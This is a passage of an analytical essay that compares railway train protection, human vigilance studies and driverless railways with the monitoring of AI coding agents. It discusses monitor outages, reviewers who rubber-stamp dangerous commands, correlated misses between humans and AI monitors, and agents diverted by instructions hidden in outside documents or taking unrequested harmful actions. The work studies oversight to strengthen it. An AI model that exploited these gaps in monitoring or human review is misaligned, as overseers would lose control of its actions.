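The railroads' own checks may have hidden the problem. Railroads are supposed to test whether crews follow the rules, but the regulator found that where PTC was in use, there were too few representative tests of whether crews could stop within half their range of vision. A supervisor who checks only that a train stayed below 20 mph repeats a check PTC has already made. The regulator recommended testing more trains that follow others into occupied track, and reviewing onboard video and data recorders as part of those tests where feasible.

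The evidence for over-reliance is suggestive at best. The findings are preliminary, and the advisory doesn't identify which of the seven trains were in Restricted Mode. Two were going faster than 20 mph when they collided, so their crews can't simply have been relying on a working 20 mph limit. The regulator also mentions distraction, poor train handling and failure to slow down in poor visibility. Similar collisions happened before PTC, and a list of seven can't show whether they have become more common. Over-reliance is still a plausible explanation for some of these seven collisions, and controlled studies of people who back up automatic systems can test it more directly.

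The collisions also show a weakness in the 2024 proposal, which would require trains to run at restricted speed after 24 hours without PTC. Safety at restricted speed depends almost entirely on the crew judging how far they can see. Lower speeds would make any collision less severe, but crews would do far more of the kind of driving that went wrong in these collisions.

### When an AI monitor is down

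An AI monitor can also stop working, for instance because its model is overloaded or the software loses its connection to it. The developer must then decide who can let agents continue, and under what limits. The simplest rule is to block every action that needs a check until the monitor returns. This resembles the US rule for trains that haven't yet left, and it does little harm if the work can wait. But railroads have pushed to have their rule relaxed, and a developer with thousands of stalled customers would be under similar pressure to switch the check off.

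Writing the limits in advance, based on which safeguards still work, would be safer. If the sandbox is intact, agents could keep editing files inside it. If people are available to approve commands, agents could also use the network, but only as fast as those people can read the requests. If neither safeguard is available, an agent could continue to the next point where it can safely stop, much as a train with defective equipment continues to a repair location.

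Human approval is probably the weakest of these fallbacks. In OpenAI's snapshot, losing the monitor would have raised the number of requests the user had to review from three to 720. A user accustomed to reading three won't read 720 carefully, so the developer would need to reduce what agents attempt during an outage. Limiting agents to 20 commands an hour would have the same flaw as limiting trains to 20 mph, because a single command could still delete a customer's database.

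The team whose product has stopped working shouldn't decide how long the product can run unmonitored. In Florida, the railroads had to ask the regulator for permission, which expired after less than four days. A developer could let a separate safety team make a similar decision and have the software enforce the time limit. The developer could also store every action taken during the outage and run the monitor on them afterwards to see which ones it would have blocked.

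### Whether PTC has reduced accidents

Most of the long fall in main-line collisions came before PTC. DiVito reports a drop of 91% between 1975 and 2018, which implies about 22 collisions in 2018:

| Year | Main-line collisions |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 244 |
| 1985 | 100 |
| 1995 | 77 |
| 2005 | 79 |
| 2015 | 19 |
| 2018 | about 22 |
| 2020 | 4 (preliminary) |

Collisions fell by about three-quarters between 2005 and 2015 alone, when most lines still had no working PTC.

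The fall from about 22 collisions to four between 2018 and 2020 is more interesting, because railroads were completing the system in those years. If the underlying rate had stayed at 22 a year, the chance of four or fewer collisions would have been less than one in 100,000, so luck is a poor explanation. Traffic also fell during the pandemic, but by much less than the roughly four-fifths drop in collisions.

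Even so, these numbers can't isolate the effect of PTC. Many lines already had it by 2018, so that year isn't a clean baseline, and 2020 was an unusual year for railroads. The counts also include collisions that PTC isn't designed to prevent. DiVito gives a total of 588 collisions for the whole period, which is far too low to fit the yearly counts, so either one of the figures is wrong or they measure different things.

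Collisions are now so rare that later totals won't quickly show whether a new version of PTC has halved the risk. If the average is four a year, about one year in four will have two or fewer by chance, so a single good year would be weak evidence of that improvement.

Simulations can estimate the effect without waiting for accidents. The Federal Railroad Administration (2014) published a model of train movements around San Bernardino, California. Without PTC, the model predicted a head-on collision every 4.5 years, a rear-end collision every 11.8 years, a sideswipe every 2.6 years and an overspeed derailment every 8.6 years, or about four accidents every five years in total. The PTC system that most freight railroads later adopted removed nearly all of this risk in the model. The result depends on assumptions about how often crews make mistakes and how PTC behaves, so it still needs checking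 against experience.

A better test would compare accidents per train-mile in the same year on lines with and without PTC, which is possible because railroads switched it on at different times on different lines. This would remove the effect of national trends. Researchers would still need to allow for differences between the lines, because railroads may have started with the easiest or the busiest ones.

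Researchers could also count the times PTC stopped a train that would otherwise have passed its limit. These events should be much more common than collisions, and they are closer to what PTC does. But not every one would be a prevented accident, because many trains that pass a red signal don't hit anything.

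## Studies of people who back up an automatic system

Researchers can test whether people rely too much on automatic equipment by giving them a system to watch, making it fail and recording what they notice. The results matter to any AI developer who expects a person to catch problems that an AI monitor misses.

### The work that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of the problem. Bainbridge, a psychologist who wrote mainly about industrial plants, pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the ones they couldn't automate. The operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

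Taking over from an automatic system is hard because skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant smoothly to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. An experienced operator who has only watched the plant for a long time may control it like a beginner. People usually have to take over after something has gone wrong, which makes the job require more skill than usual.

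The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over within seconds must act on much less information.

Watching an automatic system is also difficult, and Bainbridge called the job "very boring but very responsible". If a computer decides faster than a person can and uses more information, the person can't check each decision and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

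Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, with little data of its own. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills that operators had gained from manual control, which later generations wouldn't have. Similarly, many of the people who now review AI agents' code learned by writing code themselves, so studies of them may overstate how well their successors will review it.

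### Attention during a long watch

In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer and report its occasional double steps. They missed more of these as time went on, and the decline in detection was clear after the first half hour. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed.

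A watcher may miss more because they can no longer tell targets from other events so well, or because they have become more reluctant to report one. Researchers separate these explanations by comparing the share of targets people catch, H, with the share of harmless events they flag, F. A watcher's sensitivity is:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a watcher at first catches 80% of targets and flags 5% of harmless events, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Later the watcher catches only 60% of targets. If the watcher has only become more reluctant to flag events, d′ stays the same and false alarms fall to about 1.3%. If false alarms stay at 5%, d′ has fallen to about 1.9.

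Researchers disagree about whether watchers more often become less sensitive to signals or more reluctant to report them. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies, with 138 experimental conditions, found that sensitivity usually declined, with an average effect size of 0.71. That is fairly large, although the method probably gives a higher figure than the more common measure would. Reviews in the 1970s had concluded that people mostly became more reluctant. Klein and Feltmate point out that false alarms are so rare in many studies that sensitivity is hard to measure, and that some watchers may stop looking for a while. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause as an open question.

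The remedy depends on the cause. Rewarding people for reporting doubtful cases might help if they have become reluctant to report them, but it would help less if they have stopped looking.

Rare targets are harder to catch. In a 1969 experiment, researchers varied the share of events that were targets from 2% to 36%. People caught more of the targets when they were more common, though they also raised more false alarms. A person reviewing an AI agent may see one bad command in a thousand, a lower rate than any in the experiment.

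However, most of these experiments used brief signals that people could miss by looking away, while an approval prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when signals stay visible, so a reviewer who misses more bad commands as the day goes on may be missing them for a different reason.

### Train drivers in simulators and on the line

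Marinakos, Sheridan and Multer (2005), in *Effects of Supervisory Train Control Technology on Operator Attention*, tested how automation changes what a driver notices. They analyzed data from 12 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had about three hours of training in a high-speed train simulator. Each person made three 45-minute trips, controlling the speed themselves on one, setting a speed for the computer to hold on another, and leaving the speed entirely to the computer on the third.

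An average of two equipment faults occurred on each trip, and each lasted only 12 or 20 seconds unless the driver noticed and reset it:

| How the train was driven | Faults noticed, of 27 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 21 | 2 |
| Computer held a speed set by the driver | 18 | 3 |
| Computer controlled the speed | 22 | 6 |

The differences between the three modes could easily be due to chance. Time had a clearer effect than mode. Across all modes, participants noticed 22 of 27 faults in the first 15 minutes and 19 of 27 in the last 15, while false alarms fell from five to none. They became more reluctant to report a fault, but their sensitivity barely changed.

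Participants also had to stop for road vehicles stranded on the track, which the automation couldn't detect. They stopped farther from the obstruction when driving by hand. Marinakos and colleagues think that participants using the automation had to find out how fast they were going before deciding how hard to brake. The result is tentative because the differences are significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test.

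Participants were less aware of their speed under full automation than when driving by hand, and they rated full automation the least work but the most stressful. Setting the speed themselves made them more aware of it. This suggests that a small active task can keep people informed about what they may have to take over, although participants who set the speed also noticed the fewest equipment faults.

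Train protection changes the driver's job less than this, because the driver still drives. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Human Error Analyses Associated with Locomotive Cab Automation* (2022) describes ten simulator sessions with three professional drivers. The drivers used positive train control (PTC), a train protection system, and Trip Optimizer, software that can control a freight train's speed. Researchers saw three types of error, none of them while PTC was in use. One driver exceeded a speed limit by 40%, which PTC would have prevented. In another case, a driver overlooked a Trip Optimizer prompt for track information and then didn't notice when the software switched to manual control.

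A study of three drivers can reveal plausible mistakes but not how common they are. The follow-up listed in the Federal Railroad Administration's *Browse Research* had a stronger design, in which 16 professional crews drove the same 17 miles with and without automation.

Drivers using ETCS also look less at the track and more at the speed information inside the cab. For the thesis *Human factors of train driving with incab control and automation technology*, drivers wore eye trackers on their normal timetabled routes, some with conventional signals and some with ETCS. The designers partly intended this shift, since the cab screen shows the permitted speed, but the screen doesn't show obstacles such as a fallen tree. Eye tracking on real trains shows where drivers look but not what they miss, because researchers can't safely put obstacles on the line to test this.

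Simulators solve that problem but introduce others. A fault every 22 minutes is extremely frequent by railway standards, and participants know they are being tested. Both make people more alert than they would be on an ordinary shift, so the simulator results may overstate how well people watch.

### What crews told NASA about PTC

*"Reliance" and "Distraction" Effects in PTC Automation* (Sheridan, Gamst and Harvey, 1999), which the US regulator requested that year, discussed two possible side effects of PTC. Crews might rely on the equipment too much, or it might distract them from driving. Two decades later, crews complained far more about distraction.

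*Positive Train Control (PTC) Study* (Hooey, Marfise and colleagues, 2021) draws on reports from NASA's confidential system for railroad employees to report close calls. Between September 2020 and March 2021, the system received 95 reports of incidents caused primarily by PTC. NASA's analysts tried to telephone the people who had sent them. Forty agreed to answer up to 45 further questions, eight declined and 47 didn't call back.

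| What crew members said | Number, of 40 |
|---|---|
| PTC alerts directed their attention effectively | 35 |
| PTC had failed during a trip in the past three months | 31 |
| PTC had not properly enforced a known restriction in that time | 30 |
| PTC had distracted them in that time | 30 |
| The display had confused them in that time | 27 |
| PTC had increased their workload | 26 |
| They tended to rely on PTC for handling the train | 3 |

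None of the participants said that positive train control (PTC) had reduced their workload. Nineteen said that sounds distracted them, and some complained of alerts that only told them they could speed up. Others described "phantom" speed limits, including some that applied to a neighboring track. Most still found the alerts useful, so they were mainly complaining about the unnecessary ones.

The low figure for reliance is harder to believe, because people may not realize how much they rely on a system until it is missing. During a planned outage, two crew members counted on PTC to warn them about a temporary speed limit, even though their written bulletins listed the outage and they had discussed it before leaving.

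Crews were also confident about returning to driving without PTC. All 40 said they had enough time to adjust, and 34 said they needed no time at all. That makes sense, because they had been driving all along and hadn't lost the skill. But NASA's analysts had recently seen more reports in which drivers forgot that a lower speed limit applied once PTC was off.

Twenty-seven of the 40 said they had received inadequate training, or none, on what to do after a failure. Some had learned only to switch the system off or call the dispatcher.

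These numbers don't measure how often PTC distracts drivers in general. Everyone interviewed had already reported a problem with it, 35 of the 40 used the same family of equipment, and no large freight railroad took part. Many were new to the system, and nobody checked their accounts against other records. Voluntary reports can still describe problems that are not recorded elsewhere. A help desk may record that PTC failed, but it probably won't record that a driver was looking for the button to silence an alarm while approaching a road crossing.

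### People who approve an AI agent's commands

The evidence from AI is newer and less encouraging. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command. When the agent asks them to approve a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If one command in a thousand is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. Plans also give reviewers more to disagree with than single commands do, including matters of taste. Testing whether reviewers are paying attention requires showing them a command they ought to reject.

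Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in an environment built for it. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Anthropic's monitor blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The main reason seems more likely to be habit than fading attention of the kind Mackworth studied, since the requests stayed on the screen and the testers had learned from dozens of harmless ones to answer yes. Some of the gap may also come from differences in who reached 50 requests, since people who click quickly get there sooner.

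The figures also show how little these reviewers would have added to the monitor:

| | Testers rejected it | Testers approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Monitor allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the monitor would have stopped 943 commands, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands the monitor missed, but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the monitor's. Commands that look harmless to a model apparently tend to look harmless to people too. Eckhardt and Lee described this shared difficulty for separately written programs.

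The experiment probably understates how well human review can work. The testers weren't protecting their own work, and they may have known less about the code than its owner would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it published the study to explain why it was making automatic approval the default. But the testers caught only 13.6% of commands chosen to be obviously dangerous, so human review could be much better than this and still miss many of them.

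Data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Users chose their approval mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many people avoid the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or told the software to stop asking about a type of command. Bainbridge knew of a plant with the opposite problem, where managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching off the automation and running the process by hand. In both cases, people changed the arrangement to suit themselves, so a safety case that assumes they will follow it may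 be wrong.

### Where people do add safety

A person can still be a useful backup. In Marinakos and colleagues' simulator, the human driver was the only protection against a stranded car. The crews who spoke to NASA often knew about a speed limit from their paperwork when PTC failed to enforce it, and one report described PTC failing to enforce a stop signal. People also report faults that equipment doesn't detect, as the driver on the Cambrian line did when the cab screen looked wrong.

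Drivers can do this partly because they know the route. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people in the British rail industry, two of whom explained that a driver has to know about signals, level crossings and station speeds kilometers ahead. Learning a new route takes weeks or sometimes months. The researchers found their interviewees through the drivers' union, which has an interest in emphasizing the value of drivers, but drivers are in fact required to do this training.

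In most of these cases, the person had information that the automatic system lacked. Anthropic's testers usually did not, but a user who rejects an agent's plan may, because the user knows what they want and the agent has to infer it. That is a good reason to keep people involved in deciding what an agent should do, even if they are poor at checking each command.

People also need time. Bainbridge thought they could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, and software can often give them time by holding an agent's command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is compatible with its experiment if such changes are rare and the reviewer knows the system, because the testers were answering one routine request after another.

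### Changes that help people stay alert

Breaks are the best-tested remedy. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed targets and the slowing of reactions. Feedback also helps, but an ordinary reviewer of AI actions gets very little. They may never find out that they approved a bad command, and they get no response after approving a good one.

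A developer could provide feedback by adding known bad commands to the review queue and telling reviewers afterwards which ones they missed. This would also make bad commands more common, and people in laboratory studies were better at catching targets that appeared more often. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the failure rate of the automatic system itself, because operators would stop trusting it. Reviewers should therefore know that some commands are tests, and the software must never run those commands. Nobody has shown that this works for people reviewing AI agents, but it would at least let the developer measure how many bad commands they miss.

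Asking people fewer, broader questions, such as whether to approve a plan, also looks promising given how often users reject plans. But an agent can take a harmful step while carrying out a good plan, so approving the plan can't replace checking the commands.

NASA's analysts proposed letting train crews compare the limits stored in PTC with their paperwork before departure. Some crew members asked for fewer unnecessary alerts, and one wanted a "check speed" reminder whenever PTC was off. An AI developer could similarly show reviewers the monitor's record of what the user has permitted, so that they can correct it before the agent starts. These ideas are sensible, but they have not been tested.

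Bainbridge suggested that operators stay in practice by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that isn't possible. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training has to teach general ways of solving problems. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get so little practice on the job. In OpenAI's example, only three of 10,000 actions reached the user. Those three are likely to be among the hardest to judge, and the user will have had very little practice.

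## Driverless lines and crew-size disputes: when railways removed the human

People are bad at monitoring equipment that almost never fails, and some railways have responded by taking them off the train. Driverless metros have run since the early 1980s. In the United States, freight railroads want to cut train crews from two people to one and have argued with unions and regulators about it for more than a decade.

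### Enforcing limits and driving the train

Railways classify lines by grade of automation, a scale from 0 to 4:

| Grade | Who drives | Who handles doors, obstacles and emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver, without automatic protection | Driver and other staff |
| 1 | Driver, while a computer enforces limits | Driver and other staff |
| 2 | Computer, between stations | Driver in the cab |
| 3 | Computer | Attendant on the train |
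| 4 | Computer | Equipment, and staff elsewhere |

PTC and ETCS enforce limits, so a line with perfect enforcement could still be at grade 1. Driving is a separate job that includes choosing a speed, stopping at the right place and deciding what to do about a person on the track. From grade 2 upward, a second system drives, and the train protection system supervises it much as it would supervise a human driver. Engineers can then build the driving software to a lower safety integrity level, because the protection system will brake the train if the software drives too fast.

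Railways generally had automatic enforcement in place before they let a computer drive, whereas coding agents were already writing and running code when developers began building monitors to supervise them.

### Metros designed without drivers

The first fully automated metro opened in 1981. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one driverless line, up from 13 in 2000, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) from UITP, the international public transport association. These lines totaled 2,279 km, or 11% of the world's metro length.

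Driverless metro lines grew by about 980 km, or 75%, between 2020 and 2023. All metros together grew by about 3,160 km, so more than two-thirds of the added length still needed staff on the train. Driverless lines also grew more slowly than planned. UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) counted 1,026 km at the end of 2018 and said that confirmed projects would triple this by 2023, but the total reached only about 2.2 times the 2018 length.

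The Dubai Metro is typical of systems designed for driverless trains. It opened in September 2009 and has carried more than a billion passengers, according to Gulf News' *World's top 15 longest driverless Metros* (2025). Because the trains run in tunnels and on viaducts, and doors along the platform edge keep passengers off the track, very little that a driver would look out for can get in front of a train.

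Passenger numbers don't show how safe driverless metros are. A fair comparison with older metros would need to separate the effect of removing the driver from the effects of platform doors, new trains and new track. Driverless metros also have accidents. In June 2019, a driverless train in Yokohama, Japan, set off from a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen people. A wire carrying the direction command to the motors had broken, so the motors didn't reverse when the control system changed direction. A driver would probably have noticed at once, though perhaps not soon enough to stop the train.

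### Converting a line in service

Line 1 of the Paris Métro opened in 1900 and is one of the busiest in the city. To automate it, the operator installed platform doors at every station and bought new trains. Driverless trains entered service in November 2011 and ran among trains with drivers until December 2012. During the strikes of December 2019, the two driverless lines, 1 and 14, ran normally while most of the others closed or ran a reduced service.

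Nuremberg, Germany, opened a driverless line in 2008 that shared part of its route with an older line whose trains still had drivers. The older line became fully driverless in 2010. The stations use sensors instead of platform doors. If the sensors detect that someone has fallen onto the track, the control system stops approaching trains.

Running driverless trains alongside trains with drivers let the operators find problems in the driverless ones while drivers still provided part of the service. Other metros are now converting old lines, including Madrid's line 6. Community of Metros' *Metro Automation* lists the preparations, which cover staffing, emergency plans and platform doors.

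### Driverless ore trains in Australia

The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless freight trains in the Pilbara, a remote region of Western Australia, since 2018. The track is open and crosses public roads, but the company owns the railway, runs the trains and carries no passengers. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 km away, supervise the trains, and cameras cover the public crossings.

Shortly after midnight on May 13, 2024, a Rio Tinto train ran into the broken-down ore train it had been sent to recover. The collision affected 22 wagons and three locomotives but injured nobody, according to Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia*. The rail regulator first looked into how the signaling had operated and whether people had followed it, according to Mining Magazine's *Autonomous train derailment under investigation* (2024).

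Rio Tinto suspended a procedure called "on-site override" after an autonomous train collision in Australia. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reports a mining union's claims that someone had sent the override command to the wrong train and that workers repairing the disabled train had to evacuate after a mayday call. The company said nobody was near the collision. Both accounts could be true if the workers got away in time. The company remained confident in its signaling, driving software and procedures.

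If the union is right, the weak point was a manual command during a recovery. Recoveries are rare, and they bring people onto a railway that normally runs without them. The public may never get a detailed account, because Australia's accident investigator did not investigate, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*.

The company's trains had also derailed in September 2022, according to Mining Review's *Authority investigates driverless vehicle accident*, and in June 2023 and February 2024, according to MQ World. Calculating an accident rate from four incidents in about 20 months would require knowing how far the trains ran, and trains with drivers derail too. The absence of injuries is also weak evidence of safety because so few people are near the track.

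### What replaced the driver

In each case the railway needed a whole set of arrangements to do what one person had done:

| Driver's job | Driverless metro | Pilbara ore railway |
|---|---|---|
| Control speed and stop | Computer, supervised by train protection | Computer, supervised by train protection |
| Watch for people and vehicles | Closed track, with platform doors or sensors | Remote location, cameras at public crossings |
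| Get passengers on and off safely | Automatic doors, cameras, station staff | No passengers |
| Notice that something is wrong | Equipment sensors and control-room staff | Equipment sensors and control-room staff |
| Deal with a stranded train | Staff who travel to it | Repair workers and a recovery train |

Most of these arrangements reduce the need for judgment. A platform door, for example, doesn't have to recognize a child who is about to fall. People still do the last two jobs, but they work elsewhere and may take time to reach the train.

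### Why open main lines have lagged

*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that existing driverless railways needed a controlled environment, completely new infrastructure and new trains. This is slightly too strong, because Paris Metro line 1 kept its old tunnels when it became driverless. But platform doors can't close off a whole national rail network. On open track, the train itself has to do more of the driver's work, such as reading signals, reacting to unexpected events and coping with the weather. Engineers generally expect to use machine learning for the tasks that depend on sight.

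Trains also need to see farther than cars do. A British train driver should be able to see a signal for four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means from 220 to 440 m away. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) trained an image-recognition model on a public railway dataset and tested it on pictures of green signals 400 m away, which the model failed to detect. The test was small and the dataset wasn't designed for distant signals, so the result mostly shows a shortage of suitable data. A railway can also avoid the problem by sending movement authorities to the train by radio, as ETCS does.

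Radio doesn't help a train avoid a fallen tree. At 125 mph, a train that decelerates at 0.5 m/s² needs about 3.1 km to stop. If a driver or a camera detects a tree 400 m ahead, the train will still hit it at about 117 mph. On fast lines, fences and maintenance therefore prevent far more of these collisions than eyesight does. An automated system could fairly easily match a human driver at detecting obstacles at high speed, but that would not make the train safe.

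After a collision, a driver can also stop, look and warn other trains. A train without staff on board might hit something and carry on. Few people would list noticing a collision among a driver's duties, but a railway that removes its drivers needs another way to do this. *Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (2026) sets out requirements for equipment that would detect an impact or an object passing under the wheels.

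Certification is the other obstacle. *Safe and Secure Future AI-Driven Railway Technologies* (Seisenberger, ter Beek and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers can't in general certify AI-based systems under Europe's current railway standards. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) reports that no standards for certifying autonomous trains had yet been approved, but that certification looked feasible for freight and metro trains on open track under a newer standard for autonomous products. High-speed passenger trains are harder to certify because obstacle detection experiments had covered speeds only up to 120 km/h.

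Researchers have proposed limiting machine learning to perception and leaving the decision to brake to conventional software. Two detectors would check the track by different methods. One might recognize a stranded car by its wheels and the other by its radiator grille. If they kept disagreeing, the train would switch to a more cautious mode. The calculated safety of this design depends on the detectors making mistakes independently. This is doubtful for the reason Eckhardt and Lee gave, since some objects and some weather are hard for any detector.

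A monitor can also check what the perception system reports. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) describes such a monitor for trains moving around a yard. It can give strong confidence that a reported sign is really there, but it can't find signs the AI has missed. The project had to rely on other measures to catch those, including systematic testing. An AI monitor that checks only the problems an agent reports has the same limitation.

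The drivers and other railway staff whom Hunter and colleagues interviewed had little desire to remove drivers, but they liked the idea of equipment that helps a driver read signs and signals. They had an obvious interest in keeping drivers, but such equipment would also let engineers collect evidence about machine perception while a person remained responsible for the train.

### The dispute over the second crew member

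US train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The driver controls the train. The conductor is in charge of the crew, talks to dispatchers and deals with problems such as mechanical faults. In 2024, labor agreements kept every large US freight railroad from running trains with one-person crews, though some smaller railroads ran them, according to Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule*.

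Crew size became a federal issue in July 2013, when an oil train with a one-person crew ran away and derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. The driver had parked the train for the night and left, so the accident is better evidence about how one person secures a train than about how one person drives it. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a crew-size rule in 2016 but withdrew it in 2019, saying its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A court threw out the withdrawal in 2021, partly because the agency had not addressed the safety concerns people had raised.

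The agency tried again, and its final rule, *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (Federal Railroad Administration, 2024), sets out the arguments on both sides. Large railroads said their plans for one-person crews would rely substantially on PTC. They wanted to take conductors off the trains and have each conductor serve several trains in an area. Union Pacific said these conductors would be less tired because they would start each day from home. The railroads also pointed to one-person crews in Europe and at the Indiana Rail Road, a smaller company that began using them in 1997.

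The railroads had a reasonable case for ground-based conductors. Some freight trains are nearly three miles long, so a conductor may need an hour to walk to a fault at the rear. Someone in a truck could often get there sooner if there was a road, but reaching faults is only one part of the conductor's job.

The Federal Railroad Administration replied that PTC was an overlay on an operation that already had a conductor. Without the conductor, PTC would become the "sole backup" for the driver's mistakes. A second person might notice an incorrectly entered instruction that PTC would enforce. The railroads wanted the driver to confirm instructions by pressing a button, which doesn't show that the driver has understood them. PTC also had outages and gaps in coverage.

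Conductors do many things that PTC doesn't. They call out signals, apply hand brakes, check that the driver is alert and help clear a blocked road crossing for an ambulance. One former driver told the agency about a child on the track who didn't respond to the horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and got the child's attention in time.

The regulator didn't accept the foreign comparison either. European freight trains average about 40 cars, and a study commissioned by the railroads found that the European Union required both central control of signals and switches and a device that detects an unresponsive driver for one-person crews. Two US unions argued that Canada was a better comparison and that its safety rules didn't support smaller crews. The Indiana Rail Road had only about 500 miles of track, and it had told the regulator that its one-person trains carried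 a single nonhazardous commodity.

The regulator's statistics were the weakest part of its case. Accidents caused by human factors rose from 0.95 to 1.34 per million train-miles between 2013 and 2022, an increase of 41%. But most US trains had at least two crew members throughout, so the increase can't show that a second person prevents accidents. The stories from crews are evidence that conductors sometimes save lives, but they don't show how often, because few people write to a regulator about trips on which the conductor made no difference.

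### The 2024 rule and the 2026 ruling

The rule took effect in June 2024 and requires two crew members on most trains. Smaller railroads can keep one-person operations that were at least two years old, or start new ones without hazardous materials, after notifying the regulator and meeting certain conditions. These include a device that sounds an alarm when the driver has been inactive for too long and then stops the train. Large railroads need special approval, as does any railroad that wants to start carrying hazardous materials with one person. They must submit a risk assessment showing that the operation will be at least as safe as with two people.

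The Association of American Railroads called the Federal Railroad Administration's two-person crew rule "unfounded and unnecessary" (Lassen, 2024, *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews*). Six railroads and two industry groups challenged it in court. They lost by two votes to one on August 11, 2026, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2026), and the rule stayed in force.

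The majority held that the regulator didn't need accident statistics before acting, quoting an earlier opinion that an agency "need not suffer the flood before building the levee." The dissenting judge thought the regulator had failed to connect the rise in accidents with crew size. NTU's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, from a taxpayers' group that had supported the railroads, also complains that no substantial data shows two people are necessary. BLET, the drivers' union, praised the Trump administration for defending the rule, which the Biden administration had issued.

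The court decided only that the regulator had acted reasonably, which is much easier to establish than that two people are safer than one. The railroads are right that nobody has shown that two are safer, but they wanted to remove an existing protection, so it was reasonable to put the burden of proof on them. Railroads that receive special approval must report on safety every year. If any large railroad applies, these reports could eventually supply the missing data.

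### When removing staff was acceptable

The driverless lines had most of these conditions in common:

- Barriers or a remote location kept most people and vehicles away from the trains.
- A conventional protection system enforced limits on the computer that drove.
- A stopped train could usually wait safely until someone reached it.
- One organization controlled the track, the trains and the staff, so it could change them together.
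- Somebody had worked out what else the driver did and assigned those jobs to equipment or to other people.

US freight railroads wanted a smaller change, which would keep a driver on the train, but they met fewer of these conditions. Their tracks are open, their trains often run on one another's lines, and more than half the network has no PTC. The main dispute was about the last condition. Union Pacific described the conductor's job as mostly preparing trains and fixing occasional minor faults, and the regulator responded with a much longer list of duties.

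The record of driverless lines is also biased by selection, because railways automated the easiest lines first. If driverless metros have fewer accidents than metros with drivers, the reason might be that computers drive better, or that cities choose driverless trains for new lines with platform doors. The two explanations would be hard to separate even in a before-and-after study of Paris line 1, because the doors and the driverless trains were parts of the same project. Nuremberg would be a better test because it didn't add doors. No study of closed metros can show what would happen on an open main line.

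### AI tasks that resemble each kind of railway

An AI task resembles a closed metro if the developer controls both what can reach the agent and what the agent can affect. Translating a company's old code into a newer language is a good candidate if the agent works on a copy, has no network access and can run thorough tests. Sorting a fixed collection of records is another. For such tasks, people can stop approving each step and instead check the result before anyone uses it.

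The boundary of a sandbox still needs attention, as platform edges do on a metro. An agent inside may have to read documents or install software from outside, and either could contain instructions that divert it from its task. A developer can restrict these to approved sources. Like a platform door, this restriction doesn't depend on a monitor recognizing every bad instruction.

Maintaining one company's internal systems is closer to running ore trains in the Pilbara. The company sets the rules and bears most of any damage, so it may reasonably accept some incidents. It should pay particular attention to recovery. An engineer who supervises 50 agents could easily override a block on the wrong one. The software could require the engineer to confirm which agent the override applies to, and could show what else is working on the same files.

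Answering customers' emails, buying goods and giving medical advice are more like running trains on an open railway. They involve other people who behave unpredictably and may be harmed, and the developer can't put a barrier around them. A developer might want to remove human review from such work because agents have done well in sandboxes, much as large railroads cited the Indiana Rail Road. The developer should first watch reviewers at work for a few weeks, record everything they catch or correct, and identify who or what will handle each of those problems once the reviewers are gone.

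## Experiments on AI models that check other AI models

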